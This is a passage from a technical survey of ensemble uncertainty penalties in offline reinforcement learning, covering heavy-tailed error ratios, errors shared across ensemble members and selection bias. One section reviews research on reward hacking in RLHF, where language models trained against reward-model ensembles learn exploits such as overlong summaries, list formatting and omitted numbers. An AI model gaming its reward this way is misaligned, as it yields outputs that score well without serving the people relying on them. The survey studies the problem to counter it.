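Kidambi and colleagues train N = 4 networks, so the stretch factor is √1.25 = 1.118. The true value lies more than 3 sample standard deviations to one side of the ensemble mean when t₃ exceeds 3/1.118 = 2.68, which has probability 3.7%. For 5 sample standard deviations, the threshold is 4.47 and the probability is 1.0%.

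| Networks N | Beyond 3s, one side | Beyond 5s, one side | λ for one miss in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 11.4 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.52% | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.94% | 0.05% | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.13% | 3 in 10 million | 3.1 |

The heavy tail comes from chance agreement. Four independent predictions sometimes land close together even though their distribution is wide, and the penalty is then too small for reasons unrelated to the data. With N = 4, s is less than a fifth of τ at about 1% of points. The probability of such close agreement falls only as the cube of the spread among the predictions (in general, as the power N − 1), so the ratio has a power-law tail with exponent N − 1. Measuring disagreement by the largest pairwise difference, as Kidambi and colleagues do, changes the multipliers but not the exponent, because all the pairwise differences are small when the predictions cluster.

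Adding a network to the ensemble therefore reduces noise in the penalty and also thins the tail of the error ratio. Going from 4 to 10 networks lowers the λ needed for one miss in 1,000 by 60%, with no change in the accuracy of any network. Most implementations keep five networks, and at that size the tail is still heavy.

The calculation applies to one predicted quantity, but real penalties combine many. A HalfCheetah state, for example, has 17 components. If four networks disagreed independently and by similar amounts on each component, the combined estimate would have 17 × 3 = 51 degrees of freedom, and the networks would very rarely agree on all 17 by chance. But a network's outputs share its hidden layers, and a few components can dominate the sum. The effective number of degrees of freedom is therefore between 3 and 51, and the theory does not determine it more precisely.

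### The minimum over value networks as a hidden multiplier

Some offline methods use λ only implicitly. Model-free methods train a network Q(s, a) to predict the return from taking action a in state s, without learning a dynamics model. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) trains N such networks and uses their smallest prediction both in the training target and as the quantity the policy maximizes. The method, called SAC-N, modifies the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm.

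If the N predictions are draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is approximately

m − c_N σ, where c_N = Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1))

and Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. Taking the minimum is thus like subtracting a multiple of the disagreement, with N in the role of λ. The multiplier c_N is about 0.6 for two networks, 1.5 for ten and 3.0 for 500. It grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so fifty times as many networks only double it, and a multiplier of 5 would take about two million. Predictions and penalty are both in units of return here, so the multiplier needs no conversion factor and refers directly to standard deviations.

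The minimum has one advantage over an explicit multiplier, which is that if the true value is like one more draw from the same distribution as the predictions, the chance that it lies below all N of them is exactly 1/(N + 1), whatever the distribution's shape. That chance is 9% for ten networks and 0.2% for 500. When the predictions have heavy tails, the minimum moves further out by itself, which a fixed multiple of the standard deviation can't do. But it never goes below the most pessimistic network, so an error that all the networks share stays in the estimate. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the minimum as a conservative estimate of the return, which is correct only if the true value is like another draw from that distribution.

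An and colleagues find that the N a task needs varies widely. On the datasets that record a whole training run ("medium-replay" and "full-replay"), SAC-N works with five networks or fewer, which corresponds to a multiplier of at most about 1.2. On the Hopper tasks it needs 200 to 500 networks, a multiplier of about 2.7 to 3.0. If the error ratio had the same distribution on every dataset, one N should work for all of them. Most likely, disagreement understates the error more on some datasets than on others, although a large ensemble may also help by making training more stable.

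An and colleagues' own explanation concerns the slopes of the networks. If all the networks agree on the value of a recorded action, then to first order they can disagree about an unrecorded action at distance k only to the extent that their gradients with respect to the action differ. An and colleagues prove that if the gradients have length 1 and no two of them have a cosine similarity below 1 − ε, then in some direction the variance of the predictions is at most k²ε(N − 1)/(N·d), where N is the number of networks and d is the number of action dimensions. Hopper has three action dimensions, so with ε = 0.03 and many networks, the standard deviation in that direction is at most 0.1k, and taking the minimum over 500 networks subtracts at most about 0.3k. If the true value falls by k there while the networks predict no change, the error ratio is 10 or more.

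EDAC enlarges the disagreement instead of the multiplier. It adds a term to the training loss that penalises the networks for having similar gradients on recorded actions. Its average score on the D4RL locomotion tasks matches SAC-N's (85.2 against 84.5), and on Hopper it needs fewer than 50 networks instead of hundreds. But the added term changes what disagreement measures. Some of the disagreement now comes from this term, and that part grows with distance from the recorded actions whether or not the networks are more wrong there.

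The hidden multiplier can even have the wrong sign. In SAC-N, every network trains towards the same target, which already contains the minimum. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) analyses a close relative that uses the mean minus one standard deviation. If each network trains towards its own target, the final penalty is the spread of the networks' accumulated returns, which can't be negative. With a shared target, the algorithm computes a spread at each step and adds up these spreads along the chain of later states, with weights that depend on how similarly the network treats different states and actions. Some of those weights can be negative, so the total penalty can be too, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate. Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear value functions, discarded those in which the iteration might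 diverge, and found a negative penalty in 221. Each problem had only 25 transitions and 60 input features, so this shows that the failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common, and SAC-N scores well despite sharing its targets.

### Gumbel, logistic and Laplace errors

Several researchers have studied how the errors of value networks are distributed. Most of them look at the Bellman error, the difference between Q(s, a) and its training target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Least-squares training is maximum likelihood estimation if this error is normally distributed. In *Extreme Q-Learning*, Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) computed Bellman errors while a soft actor-critic agent learned to run in simulation. They found that the errors were skewed and closer to a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many draws, than to a normal one.

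Their explanation starts from the maximum in the training target. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the network's estimate of each is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the target is too high by 0.5 on average even though neither estimate is biased. Each later round of training takes a maximum over estimates that already contain this error. A classical theorem shows that the largest of many independent draws with exponential tails approaches a Gumbel distribution, and the maximum of several Gumbel variables is again Gumbel. By this argument, errors that pass through many maximizations should follow a Gumbel distribution.

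The independence assumption is the weak point. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) restates the condition that errors must be uncorrelated with the state and action and across time steps, and Garg and colleagues note that shared parameters weaken the Gumbel shape in practice. The assumption of an exponential tail matters as much for λ. Garg and colleagues replace squared error with a loss whose solution for a set of values x is β log E[e^(x/β)], where a smaller β moves the result from the mean towards the maximum. If x has a power-law upper tail, that expectation is infinite, and on a finite dataset the largest value dominates the result. With β = 1, for example, 999 values of 0 and one value of 20 give 13.1, while their mean is 0.02.

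Later papers disagree about which distribution fits Bellman errors. *LLQL* (2023) reports that a logistic distribution, which is symmetric with exponential tails, fits them better than a normal one and in most environments better than a Gumbel, both online and offline. *Symmetric Q-learning* (2024) finds that the errors drift away from the Gumbel shape during training and that details such as the target network affect them, which makes any fixed distribution hard to justify. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that the Gumbel shape fades, and that the tails look heavier later in training. All four results concern a network's fit to its own target. They are only indirect evidence about the error ratio, because a network can satisfy the Bellman equation on every recorded transition and still be badly wrong about an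 unrecorded action.

*Tackling Heavy-Tailed Q-Value Bias* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset and then continue learning in the environment, and compares their value estimates with the returns they actually collect. The errors are skewed towards overestimation and have a much higher kurtosis than a normal distribution. On one Walker2d task, an ensemble method called ENOTO overestimated by only 6 on average, but the standard deviation of its errors was 123. An ensemble can thus remove most of the average bias and still leave a wide spread of errors.

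Their method, LAROO, models the error as Laplace noise, with a density that falls exponentially on both sides. At the same variance, a Laplace variable exceeds 3 standard deviations with probability 0.72%, slightly more often than the t distribution above. It exceeds 5 with probability 0.04%, a quarter of the t's, and its one-in-a-million quantile is 9.3 standard deviations, compared with 60 for the t. By the strict definition the Laplace is not heavy-tailed, because its tail is exponential. It is a far more cautious assumption than the normal, but far less cautious than a power law.

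LAROO uses the Laplace assumption to build a loss for training, not a penalty. With x the difference between estimate and target and b the scale of the noise, the loss is

exp(−|x|/b) + |x|/b − 1

The slope of this loss never exceeds 1/b, so an enormous error affects training hardly more than a moderately large one. This stabilizes training but is a drawback for a planner that needs to avoid rare disasters. If one recorded transition in 10,000 shows a fall that the network didn't expect, the loss gives it less weight than squared error would. Guo and colleagues also assume that the noise is independent of the state and action, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that errors grow with distance from the offline data (rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.44 on a Hopper task, for two measures of distance). They report worse training with Cauchy noise than with normal noise of "the same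 mean and variance", but a Cauchy distribution has neither, so the two can only match for truncated noise or for particular samples.

The ratio of error to estimated uncertainty u can be normal even when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose errors are normal with standard deviation 0.1 at 99% of points and 5 at the remaining 1%. A histogram of all the errors has a narrow peak and very long tails, but if u equals the standard deviation at each point, the ratio is exactly normal, and λ = 3 fails 0.13% of the time. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* makes a related distinction between the histogram over many states and the distribution at each one. Long tails in a pooled histogram are a reason to suspect that λ is too small only if u does not grow where the errors do.

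### Heavy-tailed rewards

Much of the literature on "heavy-tailed" reinforcement learning concerns the rewards in the environment, not the errors of a model. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies losses (negative rewards) that satisfy only E|ℓ|^α ≤ σ^α for some α between 1 and 2, so their variance may be infinite. It gives network traffic and asset prices as examples. With known transitions and losses that may change adversarially, the learner's total shortfall against the best policy over T episodes grows as T^(1/α), up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore falls as T^(1/α − 1), so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many episodes if α = 2 and about 1,000 times as many if α = 1.5.

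Heavy tails in a model's errors and heavy tails in the outcomes it predicts can each occur without the other. The MuJoCo locomotion tasks have deterministic physics and no extreme rewards, but a learned model can still be very wrong about a posture missing from its training data. Daily stock returns can have heavy tails even when a model predicts their mean and spread correctly.

The remedies also differ. Chen and colleagues' algorithm skips losses above a threshold and adds a correction for what it left out, which is possible because it observes the extreme losses. A dynamics model's largest errors are mostly at states and actions outside the dataset, where there is no observation to skip or correct. Both problems occur when a network has to learn the mean of heavy-tailed rewards from a dataset. Jin and colleagues' multiplier does not apply in that case, because it relies on bounded rewards,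 and ordinary averages of heavy-tailed rewards concentrate more slowly.

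## Errors that all ensemble members share

When a few networks agree by chance, the penalty is too small at that point. Adding networks makes this rarer, but it doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. The five networks in the walking example overrate the leaning gait by 1.9 to 2.1 metres per second. They all share about 2 metres per second of that error, and the penalty depends only on the small differences that remain.

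### Splitting each network's error in two

Let eᵢ be the error of network i in predicting one quantity at some state and action, and write

eᵢ = c + dᵢ

where c is the shared error, the same for every network, and dᵢ is the member-specific error. Assume that over a given distribution of states and actions these terms average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, and that every eᵢ has the same variance σ². Two networks' errors then have only c in common. If ρ is the correlation between them, c has variance ρσ² and each dᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

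The error of the ensemble mean is c plus the average of the dᵢ. Averaging N uncorrelated terms divides their variance by N, so

variance of the mean's error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, use this formula to explain why averaging several agents' value estimates can help, and note that averaging does not help when ρ = 1.

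Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the networks' predictions and their mean. Subtracting the mean removes c completely. What remains for each network is dᵢ minus the average of all the d's, which has variance (1 − ρ)σ²(N − 1)/N. Hence

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(N − 1)/N

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an August preprint, derive both formulas for panels of language models that grade text. Raising ρ increases the error of the mean and reduces the disagreement, so an ensemble looks more certain as its average gets worse. Taking square roots, the ratio of typical error to typical disagreement is

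√[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / ((N − 1)(1 − ρ))]

For seven networks, in units of σ:

| Correlation ρ | Typical error of the mean | Typical disagreement | Ratio | λ that covers 3 standard deviations of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 3.27 | 9.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 10.8 | 32 |

If the errors are normal and disagreement stays at its typical value, a penalty with λ = 2 fails to cover about one error in two million when ρ = 0, 4% of errors when ρ = 0.5, and 27% when ρ = 0.9.

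The earlier calculation of chance agreement treats the true value as one more draw from the same distribution as the predictions. This gives ρ = 0.5 because each network's error combines its own deviation from the distribution's centre with the true value's deviation, which has the same variance and is shared by all the networks. Any mistake that moves all the predictions away from the truth together raises ρ.

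Adding networks barely changes the ratio when ρ is high. Going from 7 networks to 100 lowers it from 0.41 to 0.10 at ρ = 0, but only from 3.27 to 3.02 at ρ = 0.9. The effective size of an ensemble, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), is the number of independent networks whose average would be equally accurate. It can never exceed 1/ρ, however many networks are added. Seven networks have an effective size of 1.75 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.09 at ρ = 0.9.

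The formulas use a single ρ, but the correlation can differ between regions. If it is moderate near the data and close to 1 in a few unfamiliar postures, a λ chosen near the data will be far too small in those postures, and the error ratio will have a heavy tail even if every individual error is normal.

### No statistic of the ensemble reveals shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed only from the ensemble's predictions can detect shared error. Let f(s, a) be the true value of the predicted quantity and eᵢ(s, a) the error of network i, so that network i predicts f + eᵢ. For any function h(s, a), consider a second world in which the truth is f + h and network i's error is eᵢ − h. Every network makes the same predictions in both worlds, so the standard deviation, the largest pairwise difference, the minimum and any other statistic of the predictions are also the same.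 Yet if the shared error is c in the first world, it is c − h in the second.

For the leaning walker, h is 2 metres per second in the leaning posture and 0 elsewhere. The five networks predict speeds from 2.9 to 3.1 whether the true speed is 1, which makes them badly wrong, or 3, which makes them nearly right. Training another hundred networks wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because their predictions would also be the same in both.

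Afrin and Shihab state the result for graders of text, where nobody observes the true quality of an answer. An offline learner is better off because it has recorded transitions, and h must be close to zero at the recorded states and actions or the second world would contradict the data. At other states and actions, only an assumption about f can limit h. The linear model of Jin and colleagues includes such an assumption, but someone using a neural network has none to rely on and so cannot confirm from the ensemble alone that u is an admissible error estimator.

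If an outside reference is noisy, its noise enters the measured error of every network at once and looks exactly like shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that a reference with independent noise of variance τ² adds τ² to every variance and covariance of the measured errors and leaves the disagreement between networks unchanged. For example, four networks with error variance σ² = 1 and correlation ρ = 0.2 have an effective size of 2.5. Against a reference with τ² = 1, the measured correlation is (0.2 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.6 and the measured effective size is only 1.4. The same thing happens when a dynamics model is tested on recordings from a real robot, because sensor noise in the recorded next state affects all the networks' measured errors equally.

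The proposed remedy is to compute each network's error against two references whose noise is independent, then take the covariance between the two sets of errors, in which the reference noise cancels on average. This worked in simulations where the noise was independent. On real tasks, the two learned references that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they hardly measured the same thing.

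### Where shared error comes from

All the networks in an offline ensemble learn from the same dataset, so they share its gaps. If the recordings contain no falls, as in Singh's robot data, nothing in training teaches the networks to predict one. Their predictions for an unfamiliar posture may still differ, but only in how fast the robot walks, and all of them will be far from the truth.

Missing variables can also cause errors that all members share. If the robot walked on a dry floor in every recording and the state doesn't include friction, every network learns dry-floor physics. More data from the same floor would make the networks' predictions more similar, even for ice. The problem can also arise within the dataset, where the walker's steep lean always coincided with speeding up. From those transitions alone, a network can't tell whether the lean or something unrecorded caused the speed.

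The networks also share an architecture, a loss and a training procedure, and with them a way of filling gaps. Such networks tend to continue a trend smoothly, whereas a walker that leans too far falls abruptly. Ghasemipour and colleagues provide the clearest mathematical case. They analyse value networks of infinite width, for which the result of training has an explicit formula, and which differ only in their random initial weights. Each trained estimate is the sum of two parts:

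- a part that depends on the recorded rewards and is the same for every network
- a part that depends on that network's initial weights and on where the recorded states and actions lie

Only the second part produces disagreement. Changing every recorded reward would change the networks' common estimate but not their disagreement. The networks would disagree equally whether the true function continues smoothly beyond the data or drops sharply there. This holds only approximately for real ensembles, because their networks are finite and they often resample their data. Still, disagreement can reflect distance from the data, as that architecture measures it, without any information about how the true function behaves at that distance.

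Networks tend to share fewer errors when they are trained more differently. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared pairs of models from a set of 82 image classifiers and counted the images that only one model in each pair classified correctly. Pairs that differed only in their initial weights had the fewest such images. The number rose for pairs that differed in hyperparameters, then architecture, then training objective, and finally dataset. To keep accuracy from confounding the comparison, they mostly used models that were 74% to 78% accurate. Combining a standard network (76.5%) with a model trained very differently on other data (75.5%) gave 83.4% accuracy.

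Most dynamics ensembles belong at the low end of this scale because their members share an architecture and objective and differ in initial weights or resampled data. The change that separated errors most, using a different dataset, isn't available to an offline learner with only one. These results come from image classification on ordinary test images, so they establish an ordering but don't give a value of ρ for models of walking robots.

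### What bootstrapping measures

Chua and colleagues train each network on a resampled dataset. This procedure, called bootstrapping, estimates how much the fitted model would change with another dataset of the same size, collected in the same way.

The simplest case is estimating an average from n recorded values with variance s². The recorded average differs from the true average by an error with variance s²/n, and each resampled average differs from the recorded one by a further error with variance close to s²/n. All members share the first error but not the second, so ρ is about 0.5. This is the best bootstrapping can do when the model has the right form. The disagreement is about as large as the error, so a moderate λ is enough.

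Averaging bootstrapped models also needn't beat one model trained on all the data. In this example, the average of N resampled estimates has an error variance of (s²/n)(1 + 1/N), slightly higher than that of the plain average. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite a similar finding that bootstrapped ensembles of deep networks were no more accurate than a single network trained on the whole dataset. Resampling therefore provides an uncertainty estimate but loses some accuracy, which may be one reason many implementations leave it out and vary only the initial weights.

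Bootstrapping can only resample transitions that are already in the dataset. If the steep lean appears in one recorded transition, each resample has a 37% chance of missing it, and the chance that all five networks train on it is about 10%. The networks will probably disagree about the lean, and the penalty will rise. But in a dataset of a million transitions, a posture that accounts for one in 10,000 appears 100 times. Each resample contains about 63 of those 100 transitions, all with the same coincidence between leaning and speeding up, so the networks agree on the wrong answer. Resampling also doesn't add the missing falls, reveal the friction of another floor, or change how the networks extrapolate.

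### Shared targets in value ensembles

An algorithm's design can also create shared error. Many value ensembles, including SAC-N, train all their networks towards one pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the resulting penalty can have the wrong sign.

Suppose five networks overestimate the value of some unrecorded action by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the mean overestimate is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.4. A recorded transition leads to the state where the policy takes this action. If each network trains towards its own target, the overestimates at the earlier state are the same five numbers times γ, and the networks' disagreement there still indicates that the value is uncertain. If they all train towards the mean minus one standard deviation, every network's target is too high by 2.6γ. The subtraction removes part of the overestimate, but the rest becomes an error that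 all the networks share. This source then produces no disagreement at the earlier state, so no later multiplier on disagreement can remove the error.

Ghasemipour and colleagues propose MSG, which trains completely separate networks on separate targets and subtracts the standard deviation only when updating the policy. They report that it matches earlier methods on the D4RL benchmark and exceeds them by a wide margin on harder tasks, such as guiding a four-legged body through a maze. They also tried ensembles that approximate separate networks with less computation, which were competitive on the simpler tasks but failed on the harder ones. This result fits the decomposition, since members that share weights are less able to make different errors, though performance alone doesn't show that correlated errors were the cause.

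### Learned reward models

Researchers have studied shared error most directly in a neighbouring field, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, a reward model learns to score a language model's answers from people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Like a dynamics model, the reward model learns from a fixed dataset, and an optimizer then moves towards inputs unlike those in the data. Researchers in this field call model exploitation overoptimization or reward hacking.

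Two optimizers are common. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the language model itself, usually with a KL penalty that grows as its distribution of answers moves away from the starting model's.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models:

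- mean optimization uses their average
- worst-case optimization uses the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their average

Subtracting a variance instead of a standard deviation shrinks the penalty when the models nearly agree. The five predictions for the leaning walker have a standard deviation of 0.07 and a variance of 0.005, so with the same λ the variance penalty is 14 times smaller.

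A large "gold" reward model labelled pairs of answers in place of human raters, so the true reward was known. Much smaller reward models learned from these labels. The five ensemble members started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, differing only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. In one version, a quarter of the labels were made wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters.

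In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization showed no overoptimization, but optimizing the ensemble mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, both conservative methods reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

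Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO on the mean score, but only about 20% during PPO on the penalised score. Without the penalty, the optimizer moved towards answers on which the models disagreed, so much of the error it exploited must have been specific to individual models.

The experiment leaves less room for shared error than a real application does. The wrong labels were random, so they didn't favour any particular style of answer. The gold model had also learned from human comparisons, and the experiment treats any bias it acquired from them as correct. Coste and colleagues explain that worst-case optimization works as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward. If all five overrate long answers, it offers no protection.

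### Exploits that every reward model rewarded

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which also determined the sample of text each was trained on, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. A finetune ensemble consists of five reward models with the same pretraining, and a pretrain ensemble consists of five with different pretraining.

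The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged once an optimizer chose the answers. In a summarization task with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the average summary scored 0.67. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the score to 2.88 according to the model used to pick them. Models with the same pretraining scored the picked summaries at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them at 2.35. Comparison with the first group therefore gives an overestimate of 0.25, less than half the 0.53 found by comparison with the second. Models with the same pretraining share the remaining 0.28 of error, so their disagreement can't show it. The true overestimate may be larger than 0.53, because all 25 models learned from the same human comparisons.

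Greater diversity improved the results. On the same task, a much larger reward model compared the chosen summary with the starting model's. The chosen summary won for 85.3% of prompts with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of a finetune ensemble and 90.0% with the average of a pretrain ensemble. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gave 87.2% and 89.5% for the two ensembles, so the gain here came from averaging and the penalty added nothing. The penalty helped slightly with the smallest reward models on this task.

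The ensembles delayed overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it. The next table shows the evaluator's scores in a dialogue task with the smallest, 220-million-parameter reward models. The weaker KL penalty lets the optimizer move further from the starting model.

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
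| Finetune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

More optimization worsened the results in every row. The pretrain ensemble lost the least, and subtracting the standard deviation increased its loss, though small differences between individual training runs may be chance. With larger reward models, weakening the penalty this way usually still improved the score.

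The evaluator learned from the same comparisons as the models it evaluated, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a language model that had not seen those comparisons, and they found more reward hacking. The identification argument implies that this can happen, because a reference that shares the ensemble's error cannot reveal it.

*Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* found five exploits that all members of a pretrain ensemble rewarded. In the dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them hard to contradict.

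About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list form, so the data gave no evident reason to reward lists, yet separately pretrained models all came to do so. The shared error on summaries arose differently. People did prefer slightly longer summaries, and every model extended that mild preference to lengths far beyond any in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to extrapolation. Ensembles give useful uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad answers, but an optimizer can move far from it, to where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

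This evidence applies only partly to dynamics models. Reward models inherit much from pretraining, which is a source of common error that dynamics models usually lack because they start from random weights. But the length exploit requires only that ensemble members train on the same data and extrapolate its trends. Dynamics ensembles meet both conditions, and the leaning walker's error arises in the same way.

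### The effective size of panels

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent opinions a panel of nine language models from seven developers contains. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives the panel an effective size of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

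A penalty based on disagreement gives no warning when all the models make the same error. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Every model was wrong on 51 items, including those 29, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the models erred independently. Some of the correlation arises because certain sentences are ambiguous and hard for everyone. Kohli estimates that this accounts for 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on this dataset, depending on how finely the items are divided by difficulty. The answers were scored right or wrong on fixed items, with no optimizer involved.

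Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.5 to 0.6. They measured error against another learned reward model. Independent noise in that reference model would make the four models look more correlated than they are, and any mistake it shares with them would make them look less correlated.

Ensembles still help when their members share errors. With an error correlation of ρ = 0.5, an ensemble of five reduces the standard deviation of the mean's error by 23%. Afrin and Shihab prove that their bound on how much an optimizer overrates its choice falls in the same proportion, although it still grows as √(log K) with the number of candidates K. Several experiments also show that ensembles help. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that, under PPO, three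 separate reward models and one reward model with three output heads reduced overoptimization by similar amounts. This is surprising after Ghasemipour and colleagues' failures with ensembles designed to save compute, because the heads share nearly all their weights. The separate reward models may already have been so similar that sharing weights lost little. Here too, a larger model defined the true reward.

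Afrin and Shihab also ran a test on school mathematics problems, where a program can check each answer exactly. They compared panels of every size drawn from five reward models, each choosing the best of up to 32 answers. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overrated its choices less. Five other ways of using the scores, including an uncertainty penalty and the minimum, did not reliably choose correct answers more often than the plain average. With 32 candidates, the average picked a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. The small language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little power to distinguish the six rules.

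## Why the chosen plan is not a typical one

An optimizer may score thousands of plans, but the robot carries out only the one with the highest penalized score. Because of model exploitation, that plan tends to have a large error compared with its penalty. A penalty can therefore be at least as large as the error at nearly every state and action and still be too small for the chosen plan.

### Three kinds of coverage

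The coverage of a penalty depends on which points one counts:

- Average coverage counts points drawn from the behaviour data. Held-out transitions give an estimate of it, at least for errors in the predicted next state.
- Pointwise coverage concerns one fixed state and action. It is the chance, over repeated collections of the dataset, that the penalty is large enough there.
- Selected coverage is the chance that the penalty is large enough at whichever point the optimizer picks.

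Conformal prediction, a standard statistical method, makes average coverage easy to get. It measures a model's errors on held-out data and widens the model's prediction intervals until they contain, say, 95% of the held-out outcomes. The intervals will then contain new outcomes at about the same average rate for any error distribution, including heavy-tailed ones, as long as the new points come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

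Pointwise coverage is much harder. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts earlier proofs that any method achieving it for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite average length when the inputs are continuous. A finite penalty with pointwise coverage must therefore rely on some assumption about the true function, such as the linearity that Jin and colleagues assume for pessimistic value iteration.

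Average coverage also doesn't carry over to selected points. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which conformal prediction labelled compounds with a nominal error rate of 1%. Among the compounds that looked promising because the method had ruled out every label except "active", that label was wrong more than 30% of the time.

One method restores coverage for selected points by setting the interval's width using only the held-out points that the same rule would have selected. If there are none, the version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the interval infinitely wide. This would often happen in planning, since recordings of ordinary walking contain hardly any transitions that an optimizer would choose.

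### When all the candidates are equally good

Suppose an optimizer compares n plans that all have the same true value v. The model overrates plan i by sZᵢ, where s is the uncertainty estimate and Zᵢ is the plan's error ratio. With a penalty of λs, the penalized score is

v + s(Zᵢ − λ)

The plan with the largest Zᵢ wins, so if any plan has Zᵢ above λ, the winner does too, and the penalty fails to cover its error. Even when the plans have different uncertainty estimates sᵢ, if the penalty fails to cover any plan's error, it fails to cover the winner's, because a plan scores more than v exactly when its error is not covered.

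If the errors are independent and the penalty covers each of them with probability p, it covers the winner with probability pⁿ. The table gives 1 − pⁿ, the chance that it does not cover the winner.

| Coverage of each plan | 10 plans | 100 plans | 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

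If the penalty covers each of 1,000 plans with 95% probability, the chance that it covers the winner is about 5 in 10²³. Pointwise coverage therefore doesn't protect the winner. The penalty has to cover all the plans at once, which is the kind of coverage pessimistic value iteration requires. For a 95% chance of covering all 1,000 plans, the penalty has to cover each one with probability 99.995%. This takes a λ of about 3.9 if the error ratios are normal and about 16 if they follow the rescaled t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

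The percentages apply only if the plans' errors are independent, though the rule about the winner holds either way. As with neighbouring states, 1,000 variations on one gait may amount to only a few independent candidates. At the extreme, if all the plans have the same error, the penalty fails to cover the winner's error only 5% of the time.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated this situation by drawing one noisy measurement for each candidate, picking the highest, and building an ordinary 90% confidence interval around it. When all the candidates were equally good, the interval contained the winner's true value in 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. (An ordinary 90% interval lies entirely above the true value 5% of the time, so the formula above gives this result for about 93 candidates.) Coverage was 77.9% with a medium difference between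 candidates and 88.8% with a strong one.

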